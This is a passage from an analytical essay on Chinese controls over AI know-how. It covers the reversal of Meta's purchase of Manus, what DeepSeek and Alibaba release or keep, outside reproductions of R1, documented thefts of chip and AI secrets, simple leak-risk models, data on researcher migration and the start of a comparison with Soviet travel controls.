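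The hardest part of the argument is showing that there was an investment in China, since an American company bought a Singaporean one. According to the state broadcaster's commentary, the Chinese company had by then lost its core functions and kept only leftover business. The measures do not specify how strong a deal's connection to China must be, and no court will decide whether this deal's connection was strong enough, because security review decisions are final by law. The claim that Manus evaded regulation also looks weaker if officials had agreed to the move.

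Undoing a finished deal is not unusual in itself. The measures expressly allow it, and in August 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up TikTok's American business. That business had grown out of Musical.ly, an app company ByteDance had bought almost three years earlier. Musical.ly was based in Shanghai, so the American government also intervened in the sale of a company based abroad, in that case because it had users in the United States. But it did not bar ByteDance's executives from leaving the country while it decided.

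The other reading of the Manus case starts from that difference. Singapore's government said in July that the affair had broken no Singaporean law, according to a headline listed by 财新's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), so China could expect little help from the authorities there. It needed cooperation from the people involved, and it had the chief executive and the chief scientist in Beijing. An agent company is worth less to a buyer if its two leaders cannot come to work. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were trying in June to raise $1 billion to buy Manus back. The first report that Xiao was free to leave came after the buyback.

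This sequence is consistent with officials using the founders as leverage, but it would look much the same if they had kept two witnesses available for an investigation and let them go when it ended. The restriction alone also does not explain why Meta complied, since Meta owned the shares and its own executives were not in Beijing. Meta's business with Chinese advertisers may have mattered more.

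The order to undo the sale has a plausible basis in published law. The restriction on the founders, Xiao and Ji, has a much weaker one. It is a fairly clear case of coercive secrecy, because they had not agreed to it and apparently could not refuse. It is not known whether the restriction was also decisive.

### What came back

Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported, citing a person close to Manus, that former investors had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. The buyers included the Chinese internet group Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, and Tencent took over its stake. After the buyback, Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again under Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao.

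Some of the users' data was deleted instead of returned. On 11 August, Manus said it would delete what certain users had generated since the day of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world".

The know-how is harder to account for. Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when the order came, according to the law firm O'Melveny's note *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Stan reported the data firewall between the companies only in June, more than five months after the sale. Lee (2026) described the operational and data-sharing ties as fully severed by 12 June in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. A firewall stops further copying but has no effect on code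 that Meta's engineers had already read, and no public audit shows what Meta kept or deleted. It is also unclear how many of the 105 employees went back to Manus.

Meta could have learned mostly methods from Manus. Manus trains no foundation model of its own, as 虎嗅's *Manus的生存悖论* (2026) explains. It runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, and its skill is in dividing a task into steps and choosing a model for each. An agent has to reread its instructions and earlier work at every step, so the models Manus used took in about 100 times as much text as they produced. Manus therefore worked hard on reusing stored computation from earlier steps, which makes rereading much cheaper. An engineer could explain the main ideas to a new colleague in an afternoon, and five months is more than enough to pick up much of the tacit knowledge too.

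The blocked sale may not matter much any more, because Meta can now study several competing agents without owning any of them. In September Xiao wrote that products like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork did not exist when his team built Manus, according to 凤凰网's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026). One fund manager quoted by Bloomberg doubted that Manus was a critical technology and saw the case mainly as a warning to companies that might develop one.

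China regained influence over Manus's future. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) presents Manus as a competitor in the Chinese market again. So far this is mostly a plan, since in late September its new assistant, Cue, was available only to early users abroad and a mainland version was still in preparation.

### How founders and investors responded

The clearest documented response comes from Chen Tianqiao, a Chinese billionaire who made his fortune in online games and now has businesses in both countries. He told Bloomberg on the record that he had prohibited sharing information or code across the border and was minimizing movements of staff, data and assets. The Manus order seems to have reduced the flow of know-how in his companies without a request from officials.

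Bloomberg's unnamed sources said at least three investment firms were discussing with founders whether to dismantle their offshore holding companies. Regulators had separately told some AI and robotics companies, including the model developer StepFun, to dismantle theirs if they wanted to list in Hong Kong, so the discussions were not purely a reaction to Manus.

Many observers expected founders to go abroad earlier instead. Fortune (2026) predicted that some would start out in Singapore or the United States, because staying in China cuts them off from American money and chips and leaving later invites an investigation. Bloomberg's sources said some small companies were considering this. Neither report names a company that has done it because of Manus, so this remains a prediction.

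Incorporating abroad from the start might not protect founders. The small companies in Bloomberg's report planned to keep hiring engineers in China as a cheap back office, which would preserve the connection to China that officials relied on in the Manus case. Founders would be safer if they moved before writing any code, hired elsewhere and stayed away from Beijing, but China would then lose their know-how before it had anything to review.

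A Shanghai consultant told Bloomberg in April that the "Manus Model" of moving to Singapore and selling to an American company was "officially dead". The investors who bought Manus back have done well. In October the company raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Even if that valuation includes the new money, the shares they bought from Meta for $2 billion were worth about $3.5 billion two months later. Chinese investors' willingness to pay such prices gives founders a reason to stay besides exit bans.

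## What still gets out: open models, papers and copied files

In March 2025, according to The Information, DeepSeek was restricting some of its researchers' travel abroad. Six months later, the journal *Nature* published the company's paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made it famous, along with the referees' questions and the company's replies. Anyone could download the model and read how DeepSeek had trained it. Alibaba also publishes many of its Qwen models, though some of its staff reportedly need permission to travel.

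Keeping engineers at home can still protect knowledge after their model is published, because the release contains only some of what they know and much of the rest is in their heads.

### What DeepSeek publishes and what it keeps

| | Published | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash and others | Models still in development |
| Methods | Technical reports on the main models; the R1 paper | Most failed experiments, and many of the tests behind each design choice |
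| Code | Programs for running models and for some difficult parts of training, such as moving data between chips | The complete training framework, called HAI-LLM |
| Data | Quantities, broad descriptions and some samples | Nearly all the training text, and the filters that selected it |

DeepSeek's releases have continued through 2026. It released V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, on 10 September and published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the model. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), covers the design, the optimisation settings and the training infrastructure. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, KV 캐시를 토큰당 890바이트로 줄이고* (2026), highlights the report's main advance, which cuts the memory the model needs for each piece of text it has processed to about a quarter of what its predecessor needed.

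DeepSeek justified retiring its larger V4-Pro by saying that V4.1-Flash had beaten it in several tests, but the same post points out that the company published no data from those tests.

The company's reports also describe successful training runs in much more detail than failed ones. The report on V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, put the cost of training at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The first version of the R1 paper included a short section on two approaches that had not worked, which is more than most companies offer. But a competitor would probably learn more from the full record of failures, because it would show which expensive experiments to skip.

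Alibaba is similarly selective about what it releases. In April 2025 it published the weights of eight Qwen3 models, and in May a technical report, but not the 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) it had trained them on. It kept its strongest model of that year, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers and sold access. According to an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), there was an open version of the much larger Qwen3.8-Max by October 2026. Alibaba therefore seems to have become more open with its largest models, although an open version may differ from the one a company sells.

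### What outsiders have rebuilt

With the weights alone, an outsider can run a model and retrain it. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in February 2025 so that it would answer questions on subjects censored in China. Making a comparable model from scratch is a much harder test of how much know-how has left China.

The basic idea behind R1 spread almost at once. DeepSeek had found that a language model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, without worked examples. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the effect in *TinyZero* (2025). They trained a model of 3 billion parameters on an arithmetic game for less than $30, and it learned to check and revise its own attempts. This confirmed the idea, but the model was trained on only one number game and was far less capable than R1.

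Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, started a larger project called Open-R1 to fill in the missing data and code. Its team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 350,000 worked solutions written by R1. The model scored 52.7 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's model of the same size, and 89.0 percent against 93.5 on an easier set of mathematics problems. Open-R1 roughly matched one of DeepSeek's smaller models, but because it trained on R1's solutions, it did not show that anyone could do without DeepSeek's weights.

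The most informative attempt came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried to match the score of 47 that DeepSeek had reported for a 32-billion-parameter model on the same competition. They trained the same Qwen model with DeepSeek's published algorithm and got 30. They concluded that the R1 paper had left out important details. After changing how the algorithm handled overlong answers, which problems it trained on and how far a single update could shift the model, they reached 50 with half as many training steps.

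The 17-point gap is a rough measure of what a good technical report can leave out. Some of the gap may reflect differences in data, and this was one algorithm on one model. But the DAPO team soon filled in the missing details with its own solution, which it published with code and data in March 2025, less than two months after R1 came out.

Other companies that train very large models have also used DeepSeek's designs. Moonshot based the architecture of its Kimi K2 on V3 in 2025, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observed that the French company Mistral had done much the same with Mistral Large 3. Both companies were already experienced, and Moonshot still had to develop its own method to keep training stable at that size. Published designs probably help most where a company already has experienced engineers and enough chips.

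Travel controls could therefore still protect the judgement needed to close a gap like the one in *DAPO*, the memory of failed experiments, the choice of data, and methods for unreleased models. They cannot protect a released model or anything a competent team can work out from its report.

### Why officials and companies favour openness

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and sharing. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading that line alone, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policymakers have long insisted on both aims, even when they conflict.

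Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that MOFCOM's spokesperson made a diplomatic case when the ministry presented the October draft, linking openness to helping developing countries build their own AI. The spokesperson also promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Countries that build on Chinese models have a reason to stay on good terms with China, though the spokesperson did not say this.

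Companies have commercial reasons to release open models. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that developers who use Qwen need computing power, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. A small company can also gain foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but are happy to run a Chinese model on their own servers.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed protects a company from competitors only temporarily. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage in its team, which accumulates know-how as it works, and thought that publishing helped attract good people. If he is right, a company loses little by releasing its weights but could lose a lot when its researchers leave. It would then be fairly consistent, at least from the state's point of view, to allow open models while restricting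 researchers' travel. The restrictions might also make the company less attractive to those researchers.

### Signs of tighter limits

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to their AI models, according to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. Two of the sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The limits might apply only to future releases, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

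Reuters also found a more detailed proposal in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had suggested three tiers for open-source AI:

- a simple filing for basic tools
- a security review for more advanced technology
- a ban on public release, or release only within China, for the most sensitive models

This was advice from experts, and the government has not adopted it. In the same week as the Reuters report, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) described analysts' warnings that policy might soon change, because Chinese open models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the best American ones.

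The October draft was milder than the talks or the roundtable suggested. Besides the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, 荣 lists two other criteria, either of which is enough to restrict a large model's core technology: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or capability that ranks in the world's top ten. The computing threshold is high. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of training tokens. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The ranking criterion is much easier to meet, and 荣 counts V4-Pro among the top ten.

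DeepSeek has already published V4-Pro, so people outside China can obtain copies of the model despite the controls. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, closed, so that model has not got out in the same way.

Under the draft, a lab could release a restricted model openly with little delay, because the licence for open releases is automatic. To install the same unpublished model on a single foreign bank's servers, the lab would generally need an ordinary licence, which takes about nine weeks plus negotiations. This difference fits a policy of encouraging open releases while watching private deals, such as the sale of Manus, better than one aimed mainly at keeping the weights in China.

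So far the companies have kept publishing. DeepSeek (2026) lists an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, the day after the draft appeared. Three days later it open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models, according to a headline in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the state-affiliated account that announced the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations said AI companies could keep commercialising as usual.

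But officials now hear about some releases in advance. MiniMax's registration covers models it has not yet released as well as recent ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Once the final catalogue is in force, MOFCOM could also make open releases much harder just by ending the automatic licence. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it.

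### Theft and copying

Unpublished know-how can also leave China without anyone travelling. Most of the documented thefts involving Chinese AI and chip companies brought know-how into China, partly because American and South Korean prosecutors publicise such cases, but the thefts still show how copying happens.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. During that time he was also working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He travelled to China, but a travel ban would not have stopped him from uploading the files.

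People can also copy secrets by hand. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They alleged that one researcher had written out hundreds of production steps in a notebook. Travel controls might have had some effect in that case, because somebody had to carry the knowledge to a new employer.

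Chip designs can also leak from one Chinese company to another without anyone crossing a border. In July 2025 a Shanghai court convicted 14 people linked to Zunpai, a start-up whose founder had worked at Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon. Staff had copied out Wi-Fi chip designs or taken screenshots of them before changing jobs. The founder received a six-year sentence.

Foreign intelligence services can also break into company networks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014, show that the US National Security Agency broke into Huawei's internal network and copied emails and the source code of some products. There is no comparable public evidence about a Chinese AI lab, but American agencies now have a stronger motive than they had with Huawei's routers, and a successful theft might never become public.

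In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open over the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Wiz did not report finding weights or training methods, and it is not known whether anyone else had already copied the logs. Wiz found the database a few weeks before the first reports of travel restrictions at the company. Better server security would have done more to prevent the exposure than collecting passports.

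At the meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such a rule would cover an engineer who took files, however they left the country, but would do little to deter a foreign hacker, whom Chinese police are unlikely to catch.

### How much a travel restriction could buy

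Take again a secret method that 200 people know, this time with a 0.5 percent chance that each of them leaks it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

If a control halves each person's chance of leaking to 0.25 percent, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 39 percent. As in the earlier example, the numbers are invented and the chances are assumed to be independent. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and that a single leak gives away the whole method.

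Halving the risk is a generous assumption for a travel restriction. That would require at least half of all leaks to depend on a trip abroad, and none of the people involved to find another way to leak. If travel accounts for 30 percent of the risk instead, each person's chance of leaking falls to 0.35 percent, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 50 percent.

The benefit also depends on how long the secret would last without a leak. Judging by reasoning models, that can be a matter of months. OpenAI presented its first, o1, in September 2024 and hid both the method and the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November and in January released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics tests. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained on its models' answers, which DeepSeek denied to *Nature*'s referees, so R1 may not be a clear case of independent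 discovery. Kimi k1.5 is a better example. Moonshot trained it with a similar form of reinforcement learning and published a report on it the day R1 came out.

Models go out of date quickly too. DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Pro on 13 August 2026 and began sending its users' requests to V4.1-Flash, a model a third the size, on 14 September. MOFCOM seems to accept this, since its spokesperson promised to take technologies off the export list when they are no longer advanced, but nobody has announced a similar rule for the people on the travel lists.

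How long a method stays exclusive depends on both leaks and independent discovery. Let *λ* be the expected number of leaks per year, which is 1 in the example, and let *r* be the yearly rate at which a foreign competitor would find the method independently. If both happen at random at constant rates, the method stays exclusive for an average of 1/(*r* + *λ*) years.

| Average time to independent discovery | Exclusive for, with 1 leak a year | Exclusive for, with half as many leaks | Gain |
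|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 months | 4.8 months | About 24 days |
| 5 years | 10.0 months | 17.1 months | About 7 months |

If others would find a method within six months anyway, restricting 200 people delays its spread by less than a month, even on the generous assumption that the restriction halves the number of leaks. A restriction lasting two or three years, like the cooling-off period Xie reports for core secret-related staff, would continue long after the method had lost its value. Long restrictions make more sense for knowledge that is hard to rediscover, such as how to make a complicated production process work reliably. That may be one reason chip engineers were reportedly included.

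Officials could reply that an engineer keeps learning new secrets. By the time one method is common knowledge, she is working on the next. A foreign employer would hire her mainly for methods she has not invented yet. This is a stronger argument for restricting travel than the need to protect any particular secret. It also means the restriction has no obvious end date while she keeps doing good work.

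## Whether researchers accept the restrictions or leave

If an AI engineer stays on the travel list for as long as she does good work, she could spend most of her career on it. If engineers resent this, leaks become more likely, and Chinese labs may struggle to recruit people who are not yet on the list.

Outsiders know very little about what the restricted researchers think. They rarely speak on the record, and criticising a national security measure could get their next trip refused, or worse. There appears to be no public interview with anyone who needs approval, and no survey of them. Even Bloomberg's May report on the approval rule, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, includes no researcher's opinion of it. The remaining evidence is indirect, and nearly all of it predates the 2026 restrictions. It consists of interviews with other Chinese researchers and counts of where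 they work.

### Reasons to accept the rule

Many engineers would lose little money by staying. Damien Ma of Carnegie China described pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley salaries, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

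The pay gap is wider for a few stars. Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society's magazine that American companies were offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials probably most want the people who get such offers on the list.

Money is only one reason researchers stay in China. The Economist interviewed early-career researchers who had recently returned from the United States or had moved back and forth between the two countries. Some thought America still had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. On balance, they preferred China for its job market, interesting work and closeness to family. Someone who has settled there for those reasons might find travel restrictions annoying but tolerable.

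Patriotism is harder to measure. The Economist does not list it among the reasons, though people may not mention it to a foreign magazine. In his 2024 interview with 暗涌, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China should become a contributor to technology instead of always free-riding on others. An engineer who shares that ambition might accept some sacrifice for the country, but she might also think China gains more when its researchers travel and publish.

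The compensation promised in the 2024 state-secrets law is a weak reason for most of them, since it covers only people in secret-related posts.

### Reasons to object

Researchers who built their careers across borders have the most to lose. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked there with some of the field's best-known scientists. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Neither man is reported to be on the travel list. But researchers with such careers get ideas and job offers from foreign colleagues, and it is harder to keep up those relationships if every visit needs permission.

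Yang founded Moonshot in 2023, three years before Bloomberg reported the approval rule, so he could not have considered it when he decided to return. A new recruit knows about the press reports, but officials have published neither the list nor its criteria, so she cannot tell whether she will be put on it.

The reported extension to families could also turn people against a rule they would accept for themselves. An engineer who has to ask permission to travel gets a salary and perhaps some prestige in return, but her husband gets no prestige from it, and their daughter may have hoped to study abroad.

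### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's staff are the best-documented group of engineers whose travel a Chinese AI company has reportedly restricted. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to trace the affiliations of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The catalogue listed past or present institutions for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

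The American ties are probably overstated. The list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Liang is listed among the people who moved repeatedly between the two countries, although he studied at Zhejiang University and his known career has been entirely in China. The catalogue most likely merged some authors with other people of the same name. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree, which suggests that DeepSeek's team is even more home-grown than the figure of 111 out of 201 indicates.

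Johnston and Zegart updated the count for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after two more papers. Among 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent had ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart take this as a sign that America has trouble keeping the people it trains. But their sample included only people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so most were bound to be in China. Anyone who trained in America and stayed at Google would not be in the sample.

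In 2025, 31 people had appeared on all five papers. In the 2026 update, 31 had appeared on all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five, unless the update's stricter rules for counting authors changed the list. If so, none of them had dropped off DeepSeek's papers more than a year after The Information reported that the company was restricting travel.

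Authorship does not prove loyalty, or even that someone still works at DeepSeek, because the company also credits people who have left. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Her move shows that an engineer can change employers without leaving China. If DeepSeek was holding the others' passports, staying in the country was not entirely their choice.

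### How many leave and how many return

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. They came from a sample of 675 authors at that year's NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the group is small, the true share of similar researchers still at American institutions could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

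The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at major technology companies and five became professors at top universities. A few researchers can therefore take a lot of know-how with them, whether they move to China or leave it.

The newest large count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Ma and Binyi Yang. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, using career histories that researchers enter when they submit papers. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Among those with a Chinese first degree, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent.

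The Economist got similar results from a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It put the share of Chinese graduates working in China at 68 percent. It also found that the share of Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

These results fit with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 out of 100. They followed people who already had a place in America in 2019, while the newer counts include many who were still at school or university then. Multiplying Carnegie's percentages shows where the change came from:

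| Share of all the researchers traced | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, working in China | 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26% | 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39% |
| Chinese first degree, working elsewhere | 0.46 × 0.43 ≈ 20% | 0.57 × 0.31 ≈ 18% |

The share working abroad hardly fell. China gained mainly because many more researchers there now publish at the conference. Some of them had returned from abroad, but there was no mass return from the United States. Among researchers in the United States, the share whose first degree was from China rose by four percentage points.

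NeurIPS is also an imperfect measure of elite talent. As The Economist notes, Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at labs that publish little. The comparison between countries may therefore overstate China's elite talent.

Very few foreigners have moved to China. In Carnegie's numbers, Chinese graduates working at home account for about 39 of China's 41 percentage points, leaving about two for everyone else. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, despite a new visa for scientists and generous Chinese grants. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that person as moving from the United States to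 China, which could also describe a Chinese returnee. The ratio more likely compares Chinese researchers in America with Americans in China, since The Economist found a far higher rate of return, roughly one returnee for every two or three who stayed abroad.

None of these counts shows how researchers responded to the approval rule that Bloomberg reported in May 2026:

| Source | Group | Most recent data |
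|---|---|---|
| Zegart and Johnston | Authors of DeepSeek's first five papers | February 2025 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese researchers in America in 2019 | Late 2025 |
| Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 NeurIPS authors | 2025 |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors | 2025 |
| Hoover Institution | Authors of seven DeepSeek papers | April 2026 |

The data overlap with the milder measures of early 2025, such as the advice to avoid travel to the United States. Those measures did not noticeably reverse the trend towards staying in China, though few people were subject to them.

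### Leaving before the list

Bloomberg suggested in May that the rule may force engineers with global ambitions to choose earlier in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad. Morales, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, explained that they can still leave while they are not on the list. Officials reportedly add people according to their importance, so an engineer good enough to attract a foreign offer may already be on the list and unable to accept it.

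How strong this incentive is depends on what she expects. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will want to move abroad in five years, and that the move would then be worth a million dollars to her. If there is a 20 percent chance that she will be on the list by then, and being on it would rule out the move, the list costs her

0.3 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

on average. That might persuade someone who was already close to leaving, but it is less than the $103,265 fee that, as Stan reports, the Trump administration has proposed for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The employer would normally pay that fee, but it could discourage the employer from making an offer in the first place.

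The expected loss is much larger for an exceptional researcher. If she puts the chance of wanting to move at 50 percent, the value of moving at $10 million and the chance of being on the list at 80 percent, her expected loss is $4 million. Judging from these numbers, which are all invented, the early-departure argument seems to apply mainly to a small group of very ambitious people, probably including some of the labs' future chief scientists.

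American policy makes it harder to leave early. Students and recent graduates have the strongest reason to go, but Ma thinks tighter visa rules for Chinese graduate students are one reason more of them stay in China. In a *Washington Post* article summarised by 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), he urged the United States to withdraw a presidential order from Trump's first term that limits their entry.

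Suspicion in the United States also discourages Chinese researchers from working there. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42 percent reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. Several engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues. The Economist reports that Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they are not spies.

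Students can also go to countries other than America. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University both entered Carnegie's list of the top 20 workplaces for AI researchers in 2025. A count that includes only departures to America would miss anyone who left early for Singapore.

The RSIS analyst who warned about tacit knowledge in ChinaTechNews also thought elite researchers and founders might still be able to cross borders when students and mid-career engineers could not. The Chinese travel list seems designed to do the opposite, since it covers elites and leaves most students alone. Both restrictions could apply at once. A student could then be free to leave China but unable to get an American visa, while her professor would need permission to visit the American labs that had made offers.

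The rule may have a larger effect on Chinese researchers who are already abroad. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home, but that these "might be one way journeys." A Chinese scientist at Google who could once try a Beijing lab for a few years now risks being unable to leave again. She can avoid that risk by staying where she is, without needing a new visa. In late 2025 a doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him were returning to China. That is one student's impression, but it is close to The Economist's 28 percent. A sharp fall in the rate of return would be easier to detect than a few dozen early departures.

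Either effect will take time to appear. NeurIPS papers are usually due in May, so most of the work at the 2026 conference dates from before Bloomberg's first report. The 2027 conference will be a better test, though American visa rules may also have changed by then. A researcher could isolate the effect of the list by comparing Chinese AI engineers with other Chinese software engineers who face the same visa rules but are unlikely to need travel approval.

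### Telling compliance from consent

If DeepSeek's researchers handed over their passports when asked, they complied with the rule, but that does not show that they consented to it, which would mean agreeing freely with a real chance to refuse.

A low number of departures from China does not show whether researchers accept the restrictions, because an effective travel restriction would keep departures low either way. National counts are also too coarse to show what the restricted researchers do. 凤凰网 cites an estimate of 51,000 active AI researchers in China, so even if the list of restricted researchers had 500 names, it would cover only about 1 percent of them.

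Better evidence would come from people who still have a choice. Junior engineers might turn down promotions or sensitive projects that could put them on the list. New recruits might ask whether a job affects their travel and demand more money if it does. If a lab has to pay 15 percent more to fill a job that requires travel approval than a similar job that doesn't, candidates value their freedom to travel at roughly that much. If people with good foreign offers take the restricted job for the same pay as the unrestricted one, knowing the terms, they have probably consented.

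Returning from an approved trip is weaker evidence that a researcher accepts the restrictions. An engineer who comes home after a conference in Paris may be happy with the arrangement, or she may be returning because her husband and children in Hangzhou weren't allowed to join her. Her return would be stronger evidence if officials had already lifted the restrictions on her and her family.

An anonymous survey could help if the researchers trusted it. A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their opinion of a sensitive statement. Half the respondents say how many of four harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "Leading AI engineers should need permission to travel." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half agree with the fifth statement.

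The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method to ask Chinese citizens about the Communist Party. Support was above 90 percent when they asked directly, but between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments. A similar gap among AI engineers would not be surprising, so a company survey in which nearly everyone endorsed the travel rule would be weak evidence that they accept it. But a list experiment needs many respondents, and only officials and employers know whom to ask. With 200 respondents, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

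## Chinese and Soviet controls compared

The Soviet Union restricted its scientists' travel for most of its history, so its record shows how controls like China's work over decades.

Soviet controls changed considerably over time. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024) reports that Soviet physicists published widely in German journals around 1930 but had lost nearly all foreign contact, including personal letters, by 1938. The wartime alliance reopened some channels, and a spy scandal in 1947 closed them again. The fairest comparison with China today is the period from Stalin's death in 1953 to 1991. Soviet scientists could travel during those years but needed permission for every trip.

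### Permission for each trip

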